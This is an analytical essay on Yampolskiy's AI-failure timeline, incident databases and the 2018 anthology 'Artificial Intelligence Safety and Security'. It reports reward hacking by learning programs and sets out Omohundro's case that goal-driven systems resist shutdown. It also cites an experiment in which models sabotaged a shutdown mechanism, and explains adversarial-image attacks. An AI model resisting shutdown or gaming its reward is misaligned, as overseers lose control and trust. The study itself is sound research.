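# Roman Yampolskiy's timeline of AI failures (2016) and the anthology "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security" (2018)

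## The 2016 paper and its list of failures

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. In October 2016 he posted a paper that listed 16 AI failures, the first from 1959, and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI grew more capable. In 2018 he edited *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, an anthology of 28 chapters.

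Yampolskiy came to the subject from computer security. His doctoral thesis, finished at the University at Buffalo in 2008, was on security for online poker. Casinos had trouble with bots, programs that play in place of people, and he wrote algorithms to detect them. He told UofL News in its *Q&A* (2024) that he then realised the bots would only get better, and that the problem would matter a great deal once AI made real progress. His faculty page, *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, describes him as founder and director of Louisville's Cyber Security Lab and lists AI safety, digital forensics, behavioural biometrics and games among his interests.

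That training shows in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), which compares the two fields. When a cybersecurity system fails, someone loses money, privacy or, in a bad case, a life, but the defenders get another chance. The aim is therefore to reduce the number of successful attacks. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that AI safety has to aim for zero failures, because one failure of a sufficiently powerful system could be an unrecoverable catastrophe. They also think that zero failures is impossible, since every security system eventually fails.

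The contrast depends on how general a system is. A narrow AI works in one domain and cannot move to another unless engineers substantially redesign it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue cannot sort mail, and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson cannot drive a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can change domains, much as an average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter after a little teaching. A superintelligence far exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Yampolskiy considers safety failures in narrow AI moderate, on the same level as cybersecurity failures. All 16 failures on his list come from narrow AI.

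### The second author and the phrase "AI safety"

The paper lists two authors. The second is M. S. Spellchecker of the Microsoft Corporation, One Microsoft Way, Redmond, whose email address begins "msspell". The name appears to be a joke about the spell checker in Microsoft Word. This is an inference, but the acknowledgements also thank people on behalf of "the author", in the singular, and a footnote mentions "my average-selling book". The version published in the journal *Foresight*, Yampolskiy (2018), *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, lists Yampolskiy as the sole author.

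Yampolskiy claims credit for naming the field. Writing in the third person, he says that in 2010 he coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its shorthand, "AI Safety". He accepts that someone may have used the phrase informally before, but says that, to the best of his knowledge, he was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication and to make it popular. He notes in a footnote that "Safe AI" appears in the title of a 1995 article. The earliest work of his own that he cites is a conference paper from October 2011, so the 2010 date relies on his own account.

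The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already used the phrase in its modern sense, seven years before Yampolskiy's date. Schoon (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message sent to two mailing lists about AI in May 2003, quotes an earlier message in which Hibbard wrote that "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety is the AI's values". Yampolskiy therefore did not coin the term, though the more careful form of the claim still holds because a mailing list is not a peer-reviewed publication. Later accounts leave out the hedges. UofL News credits him with coining "AI safety" in a 2011 publication, as does the Lifeboat Foundation in *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025).

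Whether he made the term popular is harder to settle. As evidence, he links to about a dozen pages where other people use it, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 paper by researchers including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. These show that the term had spread, but not that anyone took it from him. But according to *Alignment and safety part one: what is AI safety*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, the term was adopted around 2015 by people worried about human extinction, who wanted to make their concern respectable by widening it to include problems such as self-driving car crashes.

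### What counts as a failure

Yampolskiy defines an AI failure as a mistake caused by the intelligence a system is meant to show. He excludes the accidents, some of them deadly, that software and industrial robots have caused since their early days, because the machine's intelligence played no part in them. His example, in a footnote, is Kenji Urada, a Japanese factory worker whom a robot killed in 1981. He says that most of the "AI failures" in the press also have other causes. The list includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and leaves out failures due to hacking or other intentional causes.

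He divides the remaining failures by whether the mistake arises in the performance phase, when a finished system is in use, or in the learning phase. In learning failures, the system picks up something other than what its designers wanted, usually something that accompanied it in training. Several of his examples involve a badly chosen reward, the score that a learning program tries to raise. One program learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles around its target. Another paused a video game to avoid losing, and a third touched a soccer ball repeatedly because it got credit for possession.

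Yampolskiy's best-known example of a learning mistake may never have happened. Researchers supposedly trained an image classifier on photographs of tanks and found that it had learned to tell the backgrounds apart instead. Yampolskiy calls the story "frequently cited" and takes it from a 2008 chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Incident 29* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, describes it as "potentially apocryphal". The entry's sources include *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a study by the writer Gwern Branwen that collects many variants of the tale by decade. The database dates the incident to September 2011, but that date seems to come from Branwen's page, which has the same year, and not from any experiment. A classifier could make this mistake, but the story is poor evidence that one did, and Yampolskiy leaves it out of his dated list.

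### The sixteen entries

The list starts with the General Problem Solver of 1959, a program that was meant to solve any kind of problem but, in Yampolskiy's words, "failed to solve real world problems". The entry for 1982 is Eurisko, a program that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb. One of its rules cheated by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack.

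The next entry, 27 years later, is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. For 2011, Yampolskiy lists a digital assistant that began addressing its user as "Ambulance" after the user said "call me an ambulance". For 2013, he lists neural networks that recognised objects in images of noise.

Four entries belong to 2015. An automatic email responder wrote inappropriate replies, a robot in a Volkswagen plant seized and killed a man, image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas, and the filter on YouTube's app for children let unsuitable material through. The remaining six are from 2016:

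- software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes "acted racist";
- computer-controlled characters in a video game built weapons that the designers had not authorised;
- a security patrol robot collided with a child;
- a Go program of world-champion standard lost a game;
- a Tesla driver died while the car's Autopilot was steering;
- Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, became abusive.

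The list includes both deaths and a lost board game, and it does not rate failures by harm. Yampolskiy concedes that its criteria are loose. He writes that spam filters, satellite navigation, machine translation and autocorrect go wrong all the time, and that on the most extreme reading any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI and each of its bugs is an AI failure. He does not adopt that reading, but he gives no test for which failures to count.

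### Five entries against the rules

The 1983 alarm is a borderline case. Soviet satellites detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system mistook it for missile launches. One can call this an error of judgment by a machine built to make judgments, or a fault in a sensor and software no more intelligent than a smoke detector. The rule about first occurrences is a bigger problem, because an American radar station in Greenland had already mistaken the rising moon for a missile attack in 1960.

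The footnote for the flash crash is wrong. It links to a Gawker article about software that predicts reoffending, the same article that supports the racism entry for 2016, although an earlier footnote in the paper has a correct link. The larger problem is that the crash does not belong on a list that leaves out intentional causes, if the coding in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) is right. Scott and Yampolskiy went back over many failures and coded each for the human intention behind it, on a scale that runs from accidental through negligent and intentional to malicious. They code the crash as both accidental and malicious. They describe a fall of about 9 percent in the Dow Jones index that lasted 36 minutes, and attribute it to trading programs that were badly prepared for large, strategically placed, malicious trades.

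The death at Volkswagen is hard to tell apart from the accidents that Yampolskiy excludes. A robot that handled car parts on a production line gripped a worker and crushed him against a metal plate. In their later paper, Scott and Yampolskiy group the death with other industrial accidents, including a 1984 death in which a robot weighing more than a ton came up behind its operator without warning. They attribute these accidents to a lack of thought for people who share a space with machines, and they classify the Volkswagen death as negligent and as a design fault. Even if it counted as a failure of intelligence, it would not be the first of its kind, since Urada had died 34 years earlier.

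The superweapons appeared in the space game *Elite: Dangerous*. Yampolskiy writes that the characters "designed" them, which suggests that a program invented something. The studio said at the time that a networking fault had merged the properties of separate weapons, so that a slow, powerful gun could fire at the rate of a fast, weak one. Such a fault is a bug, the kind of cause that he says is behind most press reports of AI failure.

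AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Yampolskiy includes the win in the paper's opening list of AI's achievements and the one lost game in the list of failures. The program lost that game because it misjudged the board, so the loss meets the first rule better than the other four do. But chess and Go programs had been losing to people for decades, and Deep Blue lost a whole match to Garry Kasparov in 1996. It is also doubtful that losing one game in five to a champion counts as failure. Scott and Yampolskiy borrow an engineering definition of failure as a system's inability to perform its expected function, and nobody expects a Go player to win every game.

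So none of the five clearly meets all the rules. They are not a random sample, and other entries hold up better. The gorilla labels are a clear case, because a program built solely to recognise what is in a picture got it badly wrong. Scott and Yampolskiy trace the error to a lack of training data and to implicit bias. The ambulance entry is the right kind of failure, but a minor one. Its source is a magazine article about a 2016 contest for language programs. The AI Incident Database once listed that article as an incident, then downgraded it to an "issue" after tightening its definition. In 2019 Scott and Yampolskiy openly relaxed the first rule. They write that some of their examples may look no different from failures of ordinary software, but that they include them because these examples are close enough to AI to show how AI might fail.

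### The "exponential trend"

Yampolskiy introduces the list by saying it "has an exponential trend", but he fits no curve and gives no rate. The list has one entry each for 1959, 1982, 1983, 2010, 2011 and 2013, four for 2015 and six for 2016. Ten of the 16 entries are from the last two years, so the count does rise.

The tally has a few old cases, a long gap and a cluster at the end, so it does not rise exponentially. An exponential quantity grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. An exponential curve through the running totals of three entries in 1983 and 16 in 2016 doubles about every 14 years. It would put roughly eight new entries between 1984 and 2009, but the list has none. A curve steep enough to match the jump from four entries in 2015 to six in 2016 would leave practically no chance of an entry as early as 1959 or 1983.

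The gap is partly Yampolskiy's doing, because he left out two programs that he describes shortly before the list begins and that count as failures by his definition. They are the program that circled its target on a bicycle, from a 1998 conference paper, and the one that kept touching the ball, from a 1999 paper.

The cluster at the end of the timeline is probably due in large part to how Yampolskiy found his examples. He thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying them. People asked for examples in 2016 would mostly think of what they had read recently, and the footnotes seem to reflect this. They cite *Time*, the *Guardian*, *The Verge*, Engadget, Kotaku and similar outlets, with Wikipedia for two of the older cases. Only the 2013 entry cites a research paper. This method would produce a rising count even if failures had been equally common in every decade.

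Yampolskiy's list includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, so the thousandth misfiring email filter would not be added. His prediction is about how often AI fails and how badly. Even a complete and accurate list made by his rules could not test the prediction about frequency, because it would count new kinds of failure rather than all failures. Without a scale of harm, it could not test the prediction about severity either.

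### The longer lists

The version in *Foresight* runs from 1958 to 2018, has several dozen entries and covers some of the decades that had none in the first version. Yampolskiy presents it as a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures. An intermediate version, under his name alone, appeared later in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020). It has 20 entries and ends in 2016.

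| Year | Entries in the 2016 paper | Entries in Mind Matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 1 |
| 1977 | 0 | 1 |
| 1982 | 1 | 1 |
| 1983 | 1 | 1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1 |
| 2011 | 1 | 1 |
| 2013 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 4 | 5 |
| 2016 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

The entry for 1977 is a story-writing program that had too little common sense and told "wrong" stories. The new entry for 2015 is a medical system that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. For 2016, Yampolskiy added a game-playing program that collected its reward without finishing the course, and a beauty contest whose AI judge marked down contestants with dark skin.

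The number of AI failures in 1977 or 1998 is fixed, but the number on the list depends on how hard someone has looked, and Yampolskiy found more each time he looked again. As the early decades fill in, gaps in the earlier record account for less of the sudden rise after 2010. It also becomes clearer that the first list reflected what people remembered and what the press covered, as well as how often AI failed. The list in Mind Matters shows the same problem. Read as data, it would imply that AI stopped failing in new ways after 2016, but nearly all the cases in Scott and Yampolskiy date from 2016 to 2019.

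In Mind Matters, Yampolskiy still describes the trend as exponential, and he adds that the timeline also points to events such as the "AI Winter", a period when funding and interest in the field declined. A winter might well reduce the number of failures, since fewer systems would be in use. It would also reduce the number of reports because, as Scott and Yampolskiy observe, fewer companies are then willing to call their products AI. Scott and Yampolskiy also describe the *Foresight* timeline as showing an exponential increase, now in severity as well as frequency.

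The total number of failures probably still increased, since far more AI systems were in use in 2016 than in 1983. But that reason comes from outside the list, and it concerns how much people use AI, not how capable AI is.

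## Do failures grow with capability?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predict that AI failures, and incidents in which people deliberately make AI harmful, will become more frequent and severe "proportionate to AIs' capability". The abstract has a weaker version, in which frequency and severity rise steadily. Read literally, the stronger version means that an AI twice as capable would fail twice as often and do twice the damage each time. Yampolskiy gives no unit for capability or damage, so nobody can check the proportion.

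"Frequency" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the number of failures in the world each year or the failure rate, the share of a system's uses that end in failure. Most of the evidence since 2016 suggests that the number has risen while the rate has fallen. The prediction also covers malicious incidents, which Yampolskiy left off his timeline, so the timeline could not have supported that half of the prediction.

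### Eventual failure

Yampolskiy draws one general rule from his timeline: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He uses it to forecast, for example, that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny and that a robot on Mars will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater. Most of the forecasts are very likely to come true, because a single failure at any time is enough. He also predicts that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways that a real doctor would not, which is more informative because it describes the kind of error.

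Yampolskiy pairs the rule with a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system eventually fails. He gives historical examples of people picking locks, emptying bank vaults, guessing passwords and hijacking planes, but no proof. He renamed it a "Thesis" in the journal version, which fits better because a theorem needs a proof, but Scott and Yampolskiy went back to "Theorem" in 2019.

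He also advises anyone whose security system has not failed to "just wait longer". No observation could count against a claim in that form. Scott and Yampolskiy rely on the theorem in the same way when they attribute "latent failures" to software that predicts crimes or picks out possible terrorists among air passengers.

Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of no failure in *n* uses is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 90 percent for 100 uses and 0.7 percent for 5,000. The rule holds at any constant failure rate, however low, as long as people keep using the system, because the chance of never failing shrinks towards zero.

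A system that improves can escape this. Suppose the chance of failure on the *n*th use is 1/(*n*+1)², so 1/4 on the first use, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance of getting through the first *N* uses without a failure is then

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(*N*+1)²) = (*N*+2) / (2(*N*+1)).

This falls towards one half and never goes below it. Half of all such systems would never fail, even with unlimited use.

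Eventual failure is still certain if reliability improves too slowly. If the chance of failure on the *n*th use is 1/(*n*+1), the chance of surviving *N* uses is 1/(*N*+1), which goes to zero as *N* grows. In general, if uses are independent and none is sure to fail, eventual failure is certain exactly when the chances of failure on each use add up to infinity. Whether failure is certain therefore depends on how quickly reliability improves and whether the owners retire the system first. The argument does not imply that a more capable system fails sooner or more often.

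### Only one chance

Yampolskiy treats AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs, so he expects it to have all their failures, along with failures that come from combining them and entirely new "superfailures". He also argues that a single failure of a superintelligent system might be final, which would rule out learning from mistakes.

It also rules out the usual ways of testing. Software companies release unfinished products to volunteers who report bugs, but Yampolskiy thinks this would be a bad idea with a superintelligence. A person can play the part of the AI in a test of safety measures, but only up to human level. Above that level, Yampolskiy expects that only one test run would ever be possible.

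A general AI could do everything narrow systems do without making all their mistakes, so the claim that it would inherit their failures does not follow. An adult who knows algebra, for example, no longer makes a six-year-old's errors in addition. Even when such a system does fail, the failure may not be catastrophic. A superintelligence that tells an unfunny joke has failed without hurting anyone.

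The best objection is that engineers can make catastrophic failures much less likely by stacking safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, all three fail together once in a billion times, so a catastrophe that would happen "eventually" may be too far off to matter.

Yampolskiy could reply that the safeguards would not be independent. He regards AI safety as partly an adversarial field, like cryptography. An intelligent opponent looks for flaws, and whatever gets it past one safeguard may get it past the others. This is a good reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion figure, but it does not make failure certain. Yampolskiy writes that the best we can hope for is a "probabilistically safe" system. He also allows that we may get lucky, because AGI may be impossible to build or may happen to be neutral towards humans. The question is then how large the risk is,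 and his general rules include no estimate of it.

### From a timeline to a database

Scott and Yampolskiy classify failures by their consequences, the degree of human intention, their preventability, and the stage of the product's life, from concept to decommissioning, at which the fault arose. The scheme helps people describe a failure and choose a response, though they admit that the ratings for intention and preventability are partly subjective.

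Counting failures requires a larger record. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, presented the AI Incident Database, modelled partly on aviation accident records. He cites both Yampolskiy's journal timeline and the classification paper as case studies, and says that such researchers had no way to track incidents across the whole population of AI systems. He defines an incident as a situation in which AI systems caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm.

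Yampolskiy submitted Incident 1 to the AI Incident Database, and McGregor thanks him first among the submitters. The incident, titled *Google's YouTube Kids App Presents Inappropriate Content*, is one of the timeline's entries for 2015. The database's editors date it to 19 May 2015, the date of the *Wall Street Journal* post in Yampolskiy's footnote, but a later classification on the incident's page puts it in 2016. The database also includes the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the *2010 Market Flash Crash* and Microsoft's chatbot, which is listed as *TayBot*.

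In 2022, the editors of the AI Incident Database downgraded several incidents, including the source of the ambulance entry, which reported an academic finding and no harm. Another was a test in which a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 told a mock patient to commit suicide. Nobody had put that chatbot to real use. A third was a set of Christmas carols written by a neural network, which the editors judged "in fact humorous".

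The database is therefore not a count of AI failures in Yampolskiy's sense. A lost game of Go is a failure that harms nobody, while a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording made with AI) may harm its victim because the AI worked as its user intended.

### The counts

The number of incidents recorded each year has risen steeply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022. Editors keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years change. TechRound, for instance, reported an earlier count of 346 for 2025.

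For 2026, Daniel Atherton's regular reviews show how many entries were added to the database, regardless of when the events happened. The review for August to October 2025 covers 101 entries, the next covers 108, and the one for February to April 2026 covers 109. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 for May to July.

Atherton warns against reading these clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. After noticing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which is more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter. Other entries describe incidents from years earlier, including earthquake alerts that failed in February 2023.

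The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps a larger record of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models have sorted news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events since November 2024. The OECD used an older method before then and is still relabelling the earlier cases. Part of any jump in recorded cases around that date may come from the change of method.

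Stanford HAI reports that monthly incidents in this record peaked at 435 in January 2026. Incidents and hazards together totaled about 17,629 in mid-September and, by the OECD's later count, about 19,533 at the start of December. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and in practice the category includes speeches. The hazards listed for September 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a warning from China's minister of state security and a promise by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development for safety.

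Both records depend on the press. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that systems fail less often, since more stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower that share. A survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey doesn't rely on press coverage, although it leaves out China and depends on what business leaders know and admit. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent.

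Much of the growth is deliberate misuse. TechRound reports that 179 of the 346 incidents in the earlier count for 2025 involved deepfakes. TIME found that reports of malicious use had grown the most, eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025. In Atherton's latest batch, 64 of the 148 entries involve scams, political manipulation or fake sexual images. Another 19 involve errors in legal and other formal records, and 18 involve robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Yampolskiy's prediction about malicious use has therefore held up better than his prediction about failures. Malicious use is also more directly linked to capability, because more convincing fakes are more useful to fraudsters.

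### Exposure

The number of failures on record is roughly a product:

recorded failures ≈ uses × failure rate × chance that someone reports the failure.

Suppose people use a system a million times and it fails once in 1,000 uses, which makes 1,000 failures. Its successor fails once in 10,000 uses, but people use it 100 million times, which makes 10,000 failures. The number of failures has grown tenfold even though the failure rate has dropped tenfold. If journalists also become twice as likely to report each failure, the number of reported failures grows twentyfold. The count can therefore rise whether the failure rate is falling, steady or rising.

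Capability affects this sum mainly through exposure, meaning how often people use AI and how much is at stake. People use a better system more often and for more important work. They also give it harder tasks, which pushes the failure rate back up. This is the most defensible reading of Yampolskiy's prediction, but it does not mean that failures grow in proportion to capability, and the increase is not inevitable.

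Aviation is a counterexample. McGregor notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, in part because the industry studies its accidents. Total deaths would have stayed level only if air travel had grown 81-fold. Yampolskiy could accept this and still hold to the one-chance argument, since airlines could learn from each crash.

### Severity and the strike on Minab

Trends in severity are harder to measure. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a scheme that separates tangible from intangible harm, and actual from potential harm. At that time, 214 incidents had been classified this way. Incident numbers passed 1,600 in 2026, so the classified cases are too few to show a trend.

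It can also be hard to determine whether AI caused a failure. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). During the war, US forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

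Atherton hedges the incident's title with both "purportedly" and "reportedly". The strike is one of the worst AI failures on record if the AI wrongly picked out the school as a target, but it may not be an AI failure at all by Yampolskiy's definition if people left old information in the files and did not check it. Either way, it adds one to the count, as does the next entry, about two chatbots that misidentified a photograph of the graveyard.

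### Reliability in experiments

Unlike incident records, experiments can compare older and newer models on the same tasks. Newer models generally fail less often on these tasks, but the improvement is uneven and some of the remaining errors are harder to notice.

Zhou and colleagues described how the kind of failure changed in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared older and newer models from three families on tasks of varying difficulty, such as addition and anagrams. The older models often avoided questions they could not answer. The newer models more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people who checked the answers often missed the mistakes. All of these models are now long out of date.

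Suzgun and colleagues (2025), as reported by Stanford HAI, used 13,000 questions to test whether 24 models could tell belief from knowledge. On questions about another person's false belief, the error rate was 21 percent for older models and 5 percent for newer ones. When the user held the false belief, the error rate was 47.5 percent for older models and still 37.4 percent for newer ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was over 90 percent accurate on true beliefs but only 14.4 percent accurate on users' false ones, compared with 64.4 percent for the older GPT-4o.

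A test by the firm Artificial Analysis, also in Stanford HAI's report, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when it does not have the right one. Across 26 models, the rate ranged from 22 to 94 percent. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 26 percent and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 about 61 percent. Opus still had one of the best overall results because it answered more questions correctly, so it failed less often than its rate suggests.

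These tests score one answer at a time, but small failure rates add up over a long job. If a job succeeds only when every step is right, and the steps are independent, a model that gets 97 percent of steps right succeeds at a 50-step job about 22 percent of the time. A better model that gets 99 percent of steps right succeeds at a 200-step job about 13 percent of the time. A model can therefore become more reliable at each step and still fail more often if people give it much longer jobs.

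## What the 2018 anthology contains

CRC Press published Yampolskiy's anthology, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, in the summer of 2018. In a blog post of 18 September 2018, *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, Häggström, a mathematician who wrote one of the chapters, says that the book had been out "for a month or two". Forty-six people, not including Yampolskiy, wrote the 28 chapters. According to a review by J. Beidler on the publisher's page, Yampolskiy's preface tells the history of AI through its failures, the subject of his timeline, and considers how people might have prevented them.

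Part I, "Concerns of Luminaries", reprints 11 texts that first appeared between 2000 and 2017. Part II, "Responses of Scholars", has 17 new chapters, although David Jilk had already posted a version of his in 2016. The two parts mix very different work, so the table below groups the chapters by the kind of support they offer.

| Support | Chapter | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays and forecasts | 1 | Joy | Dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
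| | 2 | Kurzweil | Defences against those dangers |
| | 9 | Brin | Different paths to AI, such as raising robots like children |
| | 13 | Frenkel | His own experience of trauma, and the mental health of AI developers |
| | 28 | Warwick | A reply to Roger Penrose's doubts that machines can understand |
| Conceptual arguments | 3 | Omohundro | Why different goals lead to similar behaviour |
| | 4 | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Ethical problems of powerful AI |
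| | 5 | Tegmark | Whether a goal can stay well defined as an AI learns physics |
| | 6 | Drexler | Getting superintelligent problem-solving safely |
| | 7 | Soares | How an AI could learn human values |
| | 12 | Bekdash | Rules for AI based on human checks and balances |
| | 15 | Herd, Read, O'Reilly and Jilk | How an agent's goals change as it learns |
| | 19 | Miller | Harmless "addictions" for a superintelligence |
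| | 26 | Umbrello and De Bellis | Designing agents around the values of those affected |
| | 27 | Walker | Whether AI should follow consequences or duties |
| Formal work | 14 | Häggström | Safe use of an untrustworthy AI that only answers questions |
| | 16 | Jilk | Limits on proving that an agent behaves well |
| | 18 | Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable | Measuring the distance between preferences and ethical principles |
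| Experiments and engineering | 8 | Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio | Printed images that fool a classifier |
| | 17 | Kuznetsov and six colleagues | Types of attack on machine learning |
| | 20 | Portugal, Santos, Pereira and Couceiro | Security of the Robot Operating System |
| Scenarios and politics | 10 | Chessen | AI propaganda and democracy |
| | 11 | Bostrom | Effects of openness in AI research |
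| | 21 | Prasad | Voting as a way to combine people's values |
| | 22 | Sotala | Many routes to an AI catastrophe |
| | 23 | Tinnirello | AI and rivalry between states |
| | 24 | Torres | Government by a friendly superintelligence |
| | 25 | Turchin and Denkenberger | Why a self-improving AI might build weapons |

The essays rely mostly on the authors' experience and judgment. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, feared machines that copy themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that defences could copy themselves too, like an immune system. Neither man gave a way to measure how likely his forecast was.

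The conceptual arguments are easier to check, because a reader can ask whether the premises hold. Several concern how to state a goal, and Bayesian Investor's blog review, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), gives two examples. Max Tegmark imagines an AI that has to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then concludes that there are no souls. Nate Soares imagines one that has to make diamond, which its programmers defined in terms of carbon atoms. When the AI comes to describe matter in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons, it is unclear which arrangements of particles it would count as carbon.

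The engineering chapters deal with systems that already existed. For instance, Portugal and colleagues examine software that many research robots run on. Its components exchange messages without encryption, so an intruder could read them. The chapter describes ways to add ordinary security.

### Omohundro on the chess robot

Steve Omohundro's chapter reprints his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a short lecture on the paper, Omohundro uses a chess-playing robot as his example. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system.

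A chess-playing robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a plan that leads to being switched off scores badly by the robot's own standard. Omohundro (2016) says in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding this logic.

A little algebra, which is not in the lecture, makes the reasoning clearer. Let *V* be how far the system expects to achieve its goal if it keeps running, and *v* how far if it is off. Suppose that resisting lowers the chance of a shutdown by *q* and costs *c*. Resisting then pays whenever

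*q*(*V* − *v*) > *c*.

A robot that expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, and none if it is shut down, gains 100 expected games by cutting the chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points. The same calculation applies to a system that makes paperclips or looks for new drugs, so very different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

Omohundro makes the same kind of argument about resources. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, and a system that values only chess has no reason of its own to care whom it hurts in getting them. He also expects such systems to improve their own software, since one improvement helps in every later game. He expects them to protect their goals from change too, because a book-loving system whose goal was changed to burning books would then act against its original goal.

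The inequality also implies that the argument fails under some conditions. A system has no reason to resist shutdown if resisting would set back its goal too much, or if people would pursue the goal just as well with the system off. Designers can also choose goals that give weight to obeying a shutdown. Omohundro allows for this in the paper, where he calls the drives tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. In the lecture he makes the stronger claim that the robot will resist.

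Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. Pulling out a plug is not a chess move, so more computing power would never lead the program to consider it. The objection is right about an ordinary chess program, but it does not answer Omohundro's case of a robot that acts in the world and can predict what happens when someone switches it off.

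The disagreement is therefore largely about which systems people will build. Eric Drexler suggests in his chapter that a very capable system need not be a strong agent, meaning one that pursues goals across long stretches of time and space. Bayesian Investor gives Google Translate as an example of a system whose goal extends only to the next sentence.

Later experiments support part of Omohundro's prediction. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave language models simple tasks and warned them of a coming shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. The experiment does not establish that the models resisted shutdown through the reasoning Omohundro described.

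### Kurakin and colleagues on printed images

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. In earlier attacks on neural networks, the attacker fed the altered file directly to the system. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether the attack still works when the altered image is printed and reaches the system through a camera.

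Their target was Inception v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. The simplest of their three attacks, the "fast" method, changes an image *X* with the true label *y* to

*X* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*X*, *y*)).

Here *J* measures how wrong the network is about the label, and its gradient ∇*J* shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the error. The attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 16 changes each by about 6 percent of the range. A person would see faint noise at most.

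The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps of this kind. The "least likely class" method also takes small steps, but moves the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, so the network might classify a dog as an aeroplane.

The researchers printed clean and altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone. Software then used QR codes in the corners of the page to crop each picture. Every test used 102 randomly chosen images. The table shows how many of these the network labelled correctly with its first guess when ε was 16.

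| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of clean prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The clean prints matter because printing and photographing cause some errors by themselves. In the fast test, the network got 20.2 percent of the clean photos wrong and 63.6 percent of the altered ones. With about 100 images, chance could shift the second figure by roughly nine points either way, far less than the 43-point gap between the two.

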